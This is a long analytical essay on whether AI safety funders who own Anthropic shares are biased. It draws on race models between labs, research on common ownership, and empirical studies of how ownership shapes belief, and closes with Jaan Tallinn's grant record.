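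These companies are an imperfect guide to Anthropic for another reason. Fried and Reiter argue that the foundations controlling Novo Nordisk and the chocolate maker Hershey have missions closely aligned with investors' interests, so severe conflicts don't arise. The two companies can therefore show what happens when owners are patient, but not whether owners would give up profit to prevent a disaster elsewhere.

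How long an owner plans to hold shares matters less when buyers can see how safe the lab is. An Anthropic employee who plans to sell in spring 2027 still benefits from a safer lab if buyers notice the improvement and pay more for the shares. If buyers can't see it, the employee gains nothing, while a nonprofit that keeps its shares for 20 years may still gain because the lab avoids accidents. But if a precaution costs the lab $1 billion, saves it $200 million and saves everyone else $10 billion, owners lose money on it however long they hold their shares.

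## Does a stake tie a funder to one lab's strategy?

Shareholders who want their lab to be careful may still disagree with other safety funders about what that requires. Anthropic builds frontier models and tries to make them safe, while some campaigners think nobody should build them for now. Owning Anthropic shares gives a funder a financial reason to prefer Anthropic's approach. But a funder who sold the shares might still be attached to the lab because they had endorsed it in public or because they work with the same people.

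### Building frontier models in order to study them

The fullest early statement of the approach is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It argues that some of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers can't study them on smaller models. It adds that some safety methods work only on large models, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need those models to prove it. It concludes that a lab that cares about safety has to work at or near the frontier.

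Anthropic admitted that safety research of this kind could speed up the release of dangerous technology. It trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research first. By the time it began selling Claude, the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By 2026 Anthropic was releasing some of the most capable models in the world.

Epoch AI estimates that open models are only about four months behind the best ones. If so, outside researchers can now study systems nearly as capable, which weakens the argument for owning a frontier lab. But they can't test a safety method while a lab is training its newest model. They also can't put their findings into the products people use, and Anthropic gave the ability to do that as another reason to run a lab.

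Anthropic's 2023 description of its strategy was more cautious than critics often suggest when they call it a bet that technical research will solve the main problems. It covered three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, a catastrophe is possible but enough scientific work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, so nobody should build it. Anthropic said it would then provide the evidence and warn others. If the situation were close to the pessimistic scenario, it might support halting AI progress while safety research continued.

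A funder could therefore follow the written strategy and end up paying for a campaign to stop development. Anthropic warned that signs of the pessimistic scenario may be "sudden and hard to spot", so when to switch to funding such a campaign depends on how the funder interprets ambiguous evidence.

### The worry about Anthropic money

Critics expect donors who got rich from Anthropic shares to fund technical research inside or alongside the labs rather than protests or campaigns for strict laws or for treaties to stop development. They think these donors assume that researchers can solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, within a few years. They think the donors also assume that more capable models make the problem easier to solve, and that research reduces the danger more than political pressure does. If those assumptions are wrong, well-funded research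 could do harm by reassuring politicians who ought to be alarmed.

AI safety depended on very few donors even before the listing. Benjamin Todd of the career advice charity 80,000 Hours estimated in early 2025 that more than half of philanthropic spending on AI safety came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation. American private foundations can't pay for election campaigns and can do little to support lobbying. Political work therefore relies on individuals giving their own money, and many of those who have just become rich enough to do so own Anthropic shares.

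The usual reply is that the shareholders believed in the strategy before they had any shares. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to pursue it, and early employees joined a small company that could easily have failed. Many would probably still fund technical research if their money were in government bonds instead.

The reply may well be right about where the belief came from, but shares could still make it harder to give up. Suppose a funder initially gives the pessimistic scenario a 20 percent chance. She then sees five independent test results, each twice as likely in that scenario as in the others, which should raise her estimate to 89 percent. If her shares lead her to treat each result as only 1.2 times as likely, a judgement that would not look unreasonable in any single case, she ends up at 38 percent and carries on as before.

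### Money

Anthropic's shares gain value if the company does well, whatever strategy it follows. If OpenAI carried out Anthropic's 2023 strategy better than Anthropic did and took Anthropic's customers, supporters of the strategy should be pleased, but Anthropic's shareholders would lose money. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if other labs did not, even shareholders who had admired the promise probably gained financially.

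The shares tie a funder to the strategy only because Anthropic's business is building frontier models, so almost any plan that requires the lab to stop will hurt the share price. Suppose a $10 million grant to a campaign group raises the chance of an open-ended ban on new models by a tenth of a percentage point. By the earlier estimate, such a ban would cost Jaan Tallinn about $11 billion, so making the grant would cost him about $11 million on average, on top of the $10 million itself. A funder with the same wealth in bonds would pay only the $10 million.

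If the $10 million went to technical research instead, the shareholder would not have that extra loss, and might gain a little if the lab could use the results. So a shareholder who thought the campaign was a slightly better use of the money would have to accept roughly twice the cost to fund it.

### Endorsement

Early investors gave Anthropic their endorsement as well as their money. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who proposed an early digital currency, says he turned down an invitation to join its first investment round. He didn't want to signal that starting another AI lab was a good idea, or that he trusted Anthropic's leaders to be careful enough. Anthropic had invited several people from communities concerned about AI risk, and Dai suspected it wanted their implicit approval.

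Dai considered a kinder explanation, that the company wanted investors who would hold it to account. But as he remembers the terms, people like him would have had no votes. They would have invested through a separate company set up for the purpose, and its manager would have voted on their behalf. Such arrangements are common in start-ups, but under this one Dai could have lent his name without gaining any influence.

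If Forbes' estimates are right, Tallinn's stake is now worth about 260 times what he paid. Had Dai invested even $1 million instead of refusing, that investment might now be worth about $260 million.

One objection to his reasoning is that an investor can buy shares and say publicly that the purchase isn't an endorsement. Other investors had plenty of money, so one person's refusal would hardly have slowed the company or made its founders poorer. If the shares were going to make somebody rich anyway, it might as well be someone who would spend the money on safety. Tallinn, who did invest, has said that the signal sent by investing made him hesitate too.

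The objection is stronger for money than for reputation, because a start-up can replace an investor's money more easily than the approval of people respected on safety. Some of Anthropic's first employees may have joined because such people seemed to approve of the lab. A disclaimer might also have been less effective than promised, because a start-up can leave an investor who criticises it out of the next funding round. Critics of the early investors believe this keeps people quiet. Nobody has shown how often it happened at Anthropic, and the company can't now stop a critic from buying its shares on the stock market.

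An early endorsement is also awkward because the investor can't know how the lab will behave later. thezvi, for example, thinks Anthropic's listing document plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. An early investor who agrees has to explain why they once thought the lab deserved support, while someone who never invested can just criticise it. Investors could make this easier by publishing a list of their doubts before they buy. They could point to it if the doubts proved justified, and engineers thinking of joining the lab could read it too.

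Buying shares in a lab today signals almost no support for its strategy, since pension funds will hold them too. The problem of seeming to endorse a lab mostly concerns a few early backers whose support was well known, and selling their shares wouldn't remove it. Moskovitz and Tuna no longer profit from Anthropic's success, but people still know that Moskovitz backed the company at the start.

### Advisers and colleagues

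New donors rarely choose grants alone. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the charity Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that relationships with philanthropic advisers may matter more to his fundraising than contact with Anthropic's employees (KSL, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). He said that anyone about to become a billionaire can expect many requests for money, and advisers help them decide whom to listen to.

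AI safety has few such advisers. Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving has suggested that only 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate grants in the field. Many of them know each other, and some know people at a lab they might be asked to judge. Donors who all rely on this group could make the same mistake even if they have never discussed a grant with one another.

Suppose an adviser has a 30 percent chance of recognising a good but unfashionable project. If ten donors consult ten independent advisers, the chance that at least one donor hears about it is 97 percent, compared with 30 percent if they all consult the same adviser. More advisers would help only if they thought differently from the existing ones. KSL reported that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, sees a great deal of room for other organisations and doesn't expect his own to be overwhelmingly dominant.

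Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that the movement encouraged people to work on AI safety at companies such as Anthropic, and that the wealth they earned there is now flowing back to groups that evaluate those companies. This could make it difficult for funders to act independently of those companies. People in the movement are used to asking whether a group's work is cost-effective, but they may find it harder to ask whether their donors' financial interests have shaped their idea of cost-effectiveness.

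A researcher who hopes for money from Anthropic's staff may soften a criticism of the company, even if those donors would have welcomed it. But donors and grantees would have friends and assumptions in common even if nobody owned shares. The shares add a large group of donors who became rich at the same time and from the same employer.

### Would owning several labs be better?

A funder who owned shares in several labs would have less reason to favour any one of them. In the earlier example, a lab worth 100 stops alone for two years and its shareholders lose about 43.5, of which 26.5 is business that goes to rivals. If an investor also owned an equally valuable rival that picked up all of that business, she would gain back the 26.5. Her net loss would be about 17 on a total of 200, or 8.5 percent.

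She would also gain less from a rule that burdened only one of her labs. But an open-ended ban on new models at every lab would still cost her 70 percent. Spreading the money across labs therefore weakens her loyalty to Anthropic but doesn't make her more open to stopping frontier AI altogether.

But an investor with shares in several labs would care more about accidents than an investor in only one. If an accident at one lab led to costly rules for the whole industry, she would bear the cost at every lab in which she held shares. If she also owned shares in banks, airlines and shops, she would bear some of the damage an AI disaster did to them. Limited liability lets investors who own only one lab ignore that damage.

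### A model of the race between labs

Owning shares in several labs might also make the race between them less dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

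The winner's safety level is also its chance of success. If the winner chooses 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

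Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by d and chooses a safety level s. To draw level, the follower must lower its own safety to s − d, and that is then its chance of success if it wins. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). Racing isn't worthwhile for the follower as long as

s − d ≤ s × (1 − e)

which simplifies to s ≤ d ÷ e. The leader can afford to be exactly that safe, up to the maximum of 1. If it were any safer, the follower would want to overtake it.

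With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Halving enmity to 0.5 raises the safety level to 0.4 and lowers the chance of disaster to 60 percent. The same formula gives these results for other leads:

| Enmity | Disaster if the lead is 0.1 | Disaster if the lead is 0.2 | Disaster if the lead is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
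| 0.5 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 20% | 0% |

A close race is dangerous even between fairly friendly teams. When every team knows the others' capabilities, adding teams increases the danger, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is 0.5, the average chance of disaster is 42 percent with two teams and 67 percent with five.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. They don't discuss shareholdings, but these might also reduce enmity in their model. Suppose the head of a lab cares only about money and owns no shares in the rival. The rival's success then pays the head nothing, just as a disaster would, so enmity is 1. If the head instead has a fifth of their money in the rival and the rest in their own lab, the rival's success pays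 them a quarter as much as their own lab's, and enmity falls to 0.75. If the heads of both labs did this, a lead of 0.2 would mean a 73 percent chance of disaster instead of 80 percent. If both had equal holdings in the two labs, enmity would be zero and neither lab would have a reason to take risks to win.

This is an inference from a very simple model. Real leaders also compete for prestige, and some believe their rivals would misuse powerful AI. Owning shares in a rival does not weaken either motive.

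It also matters who owns the shares. In the model, the teams choose how much risk to take, so the shares that matter are those held by the people who run the labs. If Tallinn bought a large stake in OpenAI, he might feel differently about the race, but Anthropic's founders would have the same reasons to win it. Those reasons would change only if the founders owned part of OpenAI themselves or the two companies owned part of each other.

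An investor with good contacts at several labs could even make the race more dangerous. In the model, teams are safest when none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if neither team knows either capability and averages 67 percent if both teams know both. A shareholder who told one lab how capable another was might cancel some of the benefit of reducing enmity.

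### Less rivalry can also mean less competition

Economists call it common ownership when the same investors own shares in competing companies. Their main fear is that the companies will compete less and customers will pay more, because the investors lose on one company what they gain on another. Suppose a price cut would earn Anthropic $2 billion and cost OpenAI $3 billion. An investor who owned only Anthropic would want the price cut, but one who owned the same fraction of both companies would lose money from it.

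The same logic could also discourage rushed releases, which would be good for safety. A common owner wouldn't want Anthropic to skip a month of tests if doing so would gain Anthropic $2 billion but lose OpenAI $3 billion. But labs also compete by making their models more reliable, and a common owner gains little when customers move from one of its labs to another whose models make fewer mistakes. Common ownership could therefore weaken the commercial reward for the kinds of safety that customers notice.

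Economists disagree about how much common ownership reduces competition in practice. Studies of American airlines, the best-known test case, have reached opposite conclusions about whether it raises fares. It is hard to explain how investors with small stakes would get managers to compete less, since few such investors give instructions about prices. The same doubt applies to safety at Anthropic, where the founders control most decisions. If passive shareholders can't make a company compete less, they probably can't get it to develop AI more slowly either.

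### Do safety donors own too much of Anthropic?

Safety donors may have a reason to own less of Anthropic even if owning shares doesn't affect their judgement. Many of them become richer at the same time if Anthropic does well, and they then compete to fund the same projects. If it fails, they all become poorer and good projects go without money. A donated dollar is therefore likely to do more good if Anthropic fails, which is when its shares are worth least.

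Suppose safety donors have $100 million between them, and Anthropic and its rivals are equally likely to lead the industry. The first $50 million spent does three units of good per dollar, and any further money does one. If the donors own only Anthropic shares, they have $180 million if it leads and $20 million if it doesn't. They do 280 million units of good if it leads and 60 million if it doesn't, an average of 170 million. If they instead own a mixture of investments worth $100 million whichever lab leads, they always do 200 million. Both portfolios are worth the same on average, but the donors do more good when their wealth varies less between the two outcomes.

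In a version of the argument that circulated among safety donors in 2026, the author guessed that about 7 percent of Anthropic would eventually go to good AI safety work, after adding up what founders, employees and investors might give. At the listing price, that would be about $105 billion, some 65 times the $1.6 billion that the author guessed donors would give safety nonprofits in 2026. The 7 percent depends on several uncertain steps, such as how much of the staff's money donors would spend well, and the author called these figures quick guesses and told readers not to rely on them.

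Anthropic's success might instead make safety funding more useful. Donors might get better access to its models and use them to do research that people now do by hand. But a successful Anthropic would probably also do some of the most promising safety work itself, leaving less for donors to fund. The argument's author thought the overall effect was unclear.

*Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* argues more broadly that all AI shares are likely to collapse if advanced AI goes badly, which is when donations are needed most. It acknowledges the objection that a fall in AI shares would more likely happen because the technology had disappointed investors, in which case there would be less danger to spend money on.

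That objection is weaker against the narrower worry that Anthropic could fail because a more reckless rival overtook it while AI kept advancing quickly. Safety donors would then have little money just when the danger was greatest. Shares in several AI companies would protect them better, and would still pay off if AI advanced faster than expected, which was the original reason for mission hedging.

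How much this applies to one donor depends on what other donors own. A small funder with the only Anthropic shares in the field would have little reason to worry about all funders losing money at once. But Tallinn, the founders and thousands of employees all own Anthropic stock, so each of them adds to a risk the others already carry.

Nonprofits that hire staff because they expect Anthropic money carry some of that risk too. Shorb told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. They lost a major backer when Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of a cryptocurrency exchange, went to prison for fraud. Even a hundred donors would be less varied than they look if they all owned Anthropic shares, because a fall in the share price would shrink all their budgets at once.

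## Does owning shares change what people believe and support?

In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grantmaker Coefficient Giving for Anthropic, to help write the document that describes how the company's model, Claude, should behave. In a post about the move, he acknowledged that owning Anthropic shares could make him less willing to push for things that would hurt the company's business. He planned to live so that he could leave the company, or see its shares lose their value, without hardship. But he expected some risk of bias to remain.

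A reader asked why he would accept the shares at all. The reader thought someone whose work includes judging a model shouldn't stand to lose a fortune if they find it unsafe.

Carlsmith agreed the conflict was real. Shares might bias his view of the danger, or he might see the danger clearly and still favor what was good for him as a shareholder. But he didn't want to turn down that much money casually. The money would let him donate, pay for his own projects, help his family and choose later jobs more freely, and he admitted that some of these reasons for taking it weren't altruistic. He decided to accept the shares for now and give them up later if his role or understanding changed.

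He was also unsure what rule would be best for everyone. If safety staff alone refused shares, their jobs would pay much less than jobs making models more capable, and some good researchers would take the better-paid work. A lab could avoid this by paying safety staff the same total in cash.

An Anthropic employee who owned shares said they barely affected his decisions. When he argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, he didn't notice the shares influencing him. He said that if money drove his decisions, he would put more effort into reducing his taxes. He thought his friends, his colleagues and his secure, prestigious job biased him far more. He guessed that living in Berkeley or San Francisco easily had ten times the effect of the shares.

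Another reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, so the employee's not noticing any influence was poor evidence that there was none. The employee accepted that outsiders could reasonably doubt him. Someone else pointed out that a larger bias from friends and colleagues is no reason to keep a smaller one from shares, since a person could refuse the shares and also plan for their colleagues' influence.

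Researchers can test this by giving shares to some people at random and comparing their views with those of people who got none. This method doesn't rely on what people notice about themselves. It also avoids the problem that people who buy a lab's shares probably thought well of it beforehand.

### Israelis who received shares before an election

*Valuing Peace* (Jha and Shayo, 2019) reports an experiment run before Israel's March 2015 election. The researchers recruited 1,345 Jewish Israelis who had voted before and offered 1,036 of them, chosen at random, either financial assets or vouchers to buy some. The assets followed the prices of Israeli or Palestinian companies and stock indices, and each portfolio started at about $50 or $100. Every week, for up to seven weeks, participants could buy or sell a tenth of their holdings. They lost that tenth if they didn't enter a decision, which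 gave them a reason to pay attention.

Israeli parties differ mainly over the conflict with the Palestinians. The left wanted to restart peace talks, and the right was sceptical of them. The two groups had voted almost identically in 2013, but in 2015 they voted like this:

| Vote in 2015 | No assets | Offered assets |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 24.8% | 30.9% |
| Centre and others | 39.4% | 37.9% |
| Right | 35.8% | 31.2% |

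After adjusting for earlier votes and personal characteristics, Jha and Shayo estimated that the assets raised support for the left by 5.9 percentage points and lowered support for the right by 4.4. The second estimate is less certain, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7 times in 100. They had recruited extra centrist voters, who change their minds more easily. When they weighted the sample to match the electorate, the estimated gain for the left fell to 4.3 points and the estimated loss for the right rose to 5.1.

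Participants were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. They answered the political questions in separate surveys, and only one person mentioned the election when asked what the investment study was for.

Personal profit doesn't explain the shift either. Hopes of peace tend to raise share prices in the region, so people who held assets on election day had a small financial reason to vote for the left. But the researchers had cashed out a third of the participants the weekend before the election, and those participants' votes shifted at least as much. Portfolios worth $50 also had almost the same effect as those worth $100.

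Participants seem instead to have changed their minds about what was good for the country. Those who received assets became more likely to expect that a peace agreement would help Israel's economy, but no more likely to expect that it would help them personally. They also followed more financial news. Among the 943 original participants the researchers reached a year later, those who had received assets were still about 5 points more likely to say they would vote for the left.

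The experiment gives some support to both sides of the argument about lab shareholders. It shows that even a small holding can change how someone votes on a matter of life and death, and that the change can outlast the holding. But these shares moved people toward peace, which benefits many people who own no shares. A change of belief caused by ownership also isn't necessarily a distortion, since conflict is expensive and some participants may have learned that.

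The direction of the effect probably depends on what makes the asset valuable. A stock index rises when a whole economy does well, and war is bad for most companies in the index. Jha and Shayo would expect a weaker effect on support for peace from large stakes in companies that benefit from conflict. Anthropic's shares gain value when one company grows, so owning them might draw a funder's attention to the benefits of reliable models and the downsides of a pause. A closer test would be to give people shares in an oil producer and track their support for a carbon tax.

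### How owners react to news

Owning something can also change how people interpret evidence about it. *Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs* (Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas, 2021) found that owners overreact to both good and bad news about what they own. In the main experiment, described in detail in the paper's 2019 version, online participants bought three of six imaginary stocks that looked identical. In each of 15 rounds, every stock rose by 6 percent or fell by 5 percent. Each stock had its own fixed chance of rising, and participants earned a bonus for estimating that chance accurately, whether or not they owned the stock. Of the 598 people who finished the task, the researchers analysed the answers of the 410 who seemed to understand it.

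Someone who reasons perfectly only needs to count the rises:

best estimate = (a + rises) ÷ (a + b + rounds)

Here a and b describe the starting guess. Setting both to 2 is like having already seen two rises and two falls. After eight rises in ten rounds, the best estimate is 10 ÷ 14, or 71 percent. After three rises in ten rounds, it is 5 ÷ 14, or 36 percent. The estimate doesn't depend on the order of the rises or on who owns the stock.

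People came close to this standard for stocks they didn't own, but gave too much weight to the latest price changes for stocks they did own. If a stock had gained more than 20 percent, owners put its chance of rising about 5 percentage points higher than non-owners did. If the stock had lost value, owners put the chance about 2 points lower. In the example, owners would say about 76 percent instead of 71 after the gain, and 34 percent instead of 36 after the loss.

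The researchers found the same pattern with a real product, a battery for charging phones. Without any information about its quality, owners wanted an average of $34.47 to give it up, while non-owners offered $28.93. The gap roughly doubled when both groups saw good customer ratings and disappeared when they saw bad ones.

Owners seem to read too much into signals about what they own because they pay more attention to those signals, as Hirshman (2020) concludes in *Three Essays on Financial Decision-Making*. Participants who were asked only about stocks they didn't own also overreacted to news about those stocks.

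These results don't fit the usual suspicion that lab shareholders explain away bad news. The earlier example, in which a funder gave too little weight to worrying test results, assumed that they do. If her shares made her overreact instead, she might treat each result as three times as likely in the pessimistic scenario when it was really only twice as likely. She would then end up 98 percent sure that nobody could make advanced AI safe, when the evidence justified only 89 percent.

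But participants were judging whether a stock would rise, and evidence of danger isn't always bad news for a lab's shares. When a lab's model breaks into another company's systems, a shareholder may mainly notice how capable the model is. Unlike a lab's early investors, participants also had no reputation to protect.

The holdings were also trivial and temporary. Samuel Hartzmark called them "light-touch ownership" in Chicago Booth's *People Overreact to News about Stocks (and Other Things) They Own*. Surveys of American consumers from 2002 to 2019 suggest the pattern also exists outside the laboratory. Stock owners expected recent market returns to continue about twice as strongly as non-owners did, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

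### Taking a side in a lawsuit

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues found more direct evidence that people favour their own side. In experiments in the 1990s, they gave pairs of students the file of a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist demanded $100,000 from a driver. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each privately guessed what a judge would award, earning a small bonus for a good guess, and then the pair tried to agree on a payment.

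Students playing the motorcyclist guessed higher amounts than students playing the driver, although both had read the same file and the bonus rewarded accuracy. When students learned their role before reading the file, 28 percent of pairs failed to agree, compared with 6 percent when they learned it afterwards. Knowing their side seems to have affected how they read the evidence.

This is a reason to ask when a funder formed their views. Carlsmith made a similar point in his own defence, saying that he had published many of his main views on AI before joining an AI company. Tallinn warned about the dangers of AI long before he invested in Anthropic in 2021. But ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so he and the other early investors already held shares when they saw nearly all the evidence about modern AI systems.

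When the researchers in these experiments explained self-serving bias to students beforehand, the students expected their opponents to have it but didn't correct for it themselves. Asking students to list the weaknesses of their own case worked much better, and cut the share of failed negotiations from 35 to 4 percent.

These were students paid a few dollars to play a role that required arguing for one side. Nobody tells a safety funder to argue for Anthropic. A funder can also want the lab to do well and still want to know the truth about its models, while the student playing the motorcyclist mainly wanted a larger payment.

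### Who pays for drug trials

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on money and expert judgement. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review of 75 papers, compares drug and medical device trials sponsored by the manufacturer with trials funded by others. Sponsored trials were 27 percent more likely to find that the product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent trials found that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials would.

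The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other trials on most standard measures of quality, and the sponsored trials were better at hiding which patients received which treatment. But the sponsored trials' conclusions matched their results less often. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

Companies might get better results because they test better drugs, so Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials of the same combinations of psychiatric drugs that had different sponsors. A drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer paid for the trial. For example, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, but in only one of three trials with other funding, according to ScienceBlog. Three trials are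 too few to prove much, but Oostrom's first analysis covered 509. She found that publication bias was an important cause, meaning that unfavourable results were less likely to be published.

A funder who owns shares in a lab and pays for tests of it is in roughly the same position as the drug company. Every test could be honest and careful, and the results could still mislead if the funder chose the tests most likely to reassure people, or if critical reports were never published. Checking the quality of each grant wouldn't reveal the problem, just as standard quality checks didn't reveal it in the drug trials.

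But the effect may well be smaller for safety funders who own shares. A drug company has a fairly clear motive for sponsoring trials, which is to sell drugs. These funders have mixed motives, because they also give away money to reduce danger.

Personal income could also matter. *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* covers 195 drug trials published in 2013. In about two thirds of them, at least one lead researcher had financial ties to the industry, such as consulting or speaking fees. These trials were more likely than the others to favour the drug, even after adjustment for who funded them. However, companies may prefer to hire researchers who already believe in their products.

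### Land titles and bank shares

Stakes outside experiments are often larger and last longer. *The Formation of Beliefs* (Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky, 2007) studied squatters on the outskirts of Buenos Aires, some of whom had gained legal ownership of their plots for reasons unrelated to their characteristics. The new owners held beliefs more favourable to free markets than their neighbours without titles.

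A plot of land matters much more to a poor family than a $100 portfolio does to most Israelis. The Anthropic employee claimed that social surroundings matter far more than shares, but surroundings can't easily explain the difference between squatters with and without titles, who lived in the same settlement. However, a land title changes daily life much more than a share certificate does, because a family with a title no longer has to fear eviction.

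Legislators who own shares resemble safety funders more closely, because their decisions can affect the shares' value. Ahmed Tahoun and Laurence van Lent studied the American bank rescue of 2008 and found that members of Congress who had more of their own money in the affected financial companies were more likely to vote for the rescue.

Unlike the Israeli voters, these politicians had chosen their investments, so a member who trusted banks might have bought bank shares and supported the rescue for the same reason. Supporting the rescue may also have been right, since many members without bank shares did so because they feared an economic collapse. Likewise, an Anthropic shareholder might have bought shares and opposed a pause because they trust the company, and they may be right to oppose it.

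### From $100 to $15 billion

Tallinn's estimated stake of $15.6 billion is 156 million times as large as the $100 portfolios in the Israeli experiment. Jha and Shayo caution that larger holdings could give people a direct financial reason to change their political behaviour, though the holdings in their experiment did not. Shares in a lab could therefore affect a billionaire both through the money at stake and through the attention that owners pay to what they own. The effect of attention may depend little on the size of the holding, since $50 portfolios had almost as much effect as $100 ones. If so, someone with a few thousand dollars of Anthropic shares could be about as susceptible to that effect as Tallinn.

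The effect of ownership on attention also weakens one of the employee's arguments. His lack of interest in tax planning suggests that he isn't greedy, but people don't need to be greedy to think more about a company they partly own. Votes still shifted among the Israelis whose assets the researchers had already cashed out, even though they had nothing left to gain.

Experience might partly protect funders. In the Israeli experiment, support for peace changed more among people who hadn't recently traded shares, perhaps because they had more to learn. A professional investor such as Tallinn already knows how markets work. But drug-trial researchers are experts too, and sponsored trials still favour the sponsor.

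None of these studies compares how much people are biased by their shares with how much they are biased by their friends and colleagues. Anthropic's staff offer a rough comparison, because early employees own far more shares than recent hires who work in the same offices. If wealth had a strong effect, early employees should be more hostile to a pause in AI development than recent hires. But early employees joined when Anthropic was small and mostly attracted people worried about AI, so any difference in views could come from the kind of people who joined at each stage.

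Even a real effect would be almost impossible to detect in one person. If owning lab shares lowered support for a pause by 5 percentage points, about as much as the assets moved votes in Israel, there would be 265 fewer supporters among Anthropic's 5,300 staff. All 5,300 could sincerely say that their shares hadn't affected their view, though 265 of them would be mistaken.

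## What have funders with stakes paid for and said?

Nobody can observe what a shareholder would have believed without the shares, but many grants are public. If a stake makes funders protect their lab, we should expect them to give little to groups that want to stop or restrict it. Jaan Tallinn is the best funder to check, because he owns an estimated 1.15 percent of Anthropic, funds AI safety work every year and publishes many of his grants.

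### Tallinn's policy and his critic

Tallinn describes his policy as, roughly, "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He defends it partly by arguing that prominent AI founders can easily raise money, so venture capital firms would probably have funded Anthropic if he hadn't. He also argues for mission hedging, because he gives away more when he is richer and thinks the world needs his donations most if AI advances quickly.

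Around the time he invested, he discussed his doubts with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which now wants governments to halt the development of AI smarter than people. He has since said it isn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined, though a difference may still emerge.

Tallinn accepts one criticism from decision theory as fair. Under functional decision theory, people should choose as if they were deciding for everyone who reasons the way they do. Tallinn's refusal to invest would hardly have slowed Anthropic on its own. But he has noted that Dustin Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit Tallinn co-founded, follow policies similar to his. If they all refused, a new lab would lose a group of backers known for caring about safety. Tallinn thinks it plausible that such backers helped Anthropic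 hire its first staff, but he isn't sure.

A critic asked Tallinn whether the safety work he paid for had made up for the extra competition his investments encouraged. He didn't claim that it had. He said that uncertainty about whether one is doing good or harm comes up regularly in his grant evaluators' debates. The critic conceded that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars elsewhere, but still thought safety donors should have agreed not to help start another company trying to build AGI.

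The critic also found Tallinn's published priorities for restricting AI too soft. These priorities included liability laws, certified data centres, speed limits and a global off-switch. The critic expected labs to go along with such schemes and undermine them later. He or she wanted Tallinn to support local residents fighting new data centres. Tallinn agreed that the list badly needed an update and passed the criticism on.

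I don't think the list is soft from a shareholder's point of view, because a speed limit or an off-switch could cost Anthropic's owners far more than any audit law. Tallinn had also owned Anthropic shares for almost two years when he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He helped fund the institute too, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026). His grants are better evidence than his signature, because signing a letter takes little commitment.

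### How his fund chooses

Tallinn makes many of his grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where about a dozen evaluators judge applications. Each evaluator estimates how much good the next dollar would do at each group, and the estimate normally falls as the group gets more money.

An evaluator might have $300,000 to divide between two groups. She values the first dollar at 10 for group A and 6 for group B, and each value falls by 1 for every $50,000 that group receives. She should give A $250,000 and B $50,000, because she would then value the next dollar at 5 for either group. Tallinn decides how much to rely on each evaluator in a similar way, and he can adjust the final amounts.

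This gives his shares less influence than they might have if he chose every grant alone. Two of the twelve evaluators in 2025 were Soares and Malo Bourgon, who lead MIRI. A funder concerned mainly with Anthropic's share price would be unlikely to have wanted their advice.

### What the grants paid for

The table sorts grants by each group's main work. The grants come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The sorting is rough because some groups do several kinds of work.

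| Main work of the group | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing for a halt to advanced AI | $0.2 million (1%) | $1.6 million (5%) |
| Seeking binding rules | $2.1 million (11%) | $3.3 million (10%) |
| Technical safety research | $2.2 million (12%) | $5.1 million (15%) |
| Testing models or rating labs | $1.1 million (6%) | $2.4 million (7%) |
| Everything else, such as biosecurity, journalism and policy research | $13.4 million (70%) | $22.0 million (64%) |
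| Total | $19.0 million | $34.3 million |

All the money for a halt in 2025 went to MIRI, whose $1.6 million grant was the third-largest on the list, up from $54,000 the year before. But MIRI could count on only $215,000 of it, because the rest was a matching pledge that Tallinn would pay only if other donors gave too. Nearly all of the support came from the three evaluators who specialised in the danger that AI will concentrate power, while the main panel, which included MIRI's leaders, recommended $46,000.

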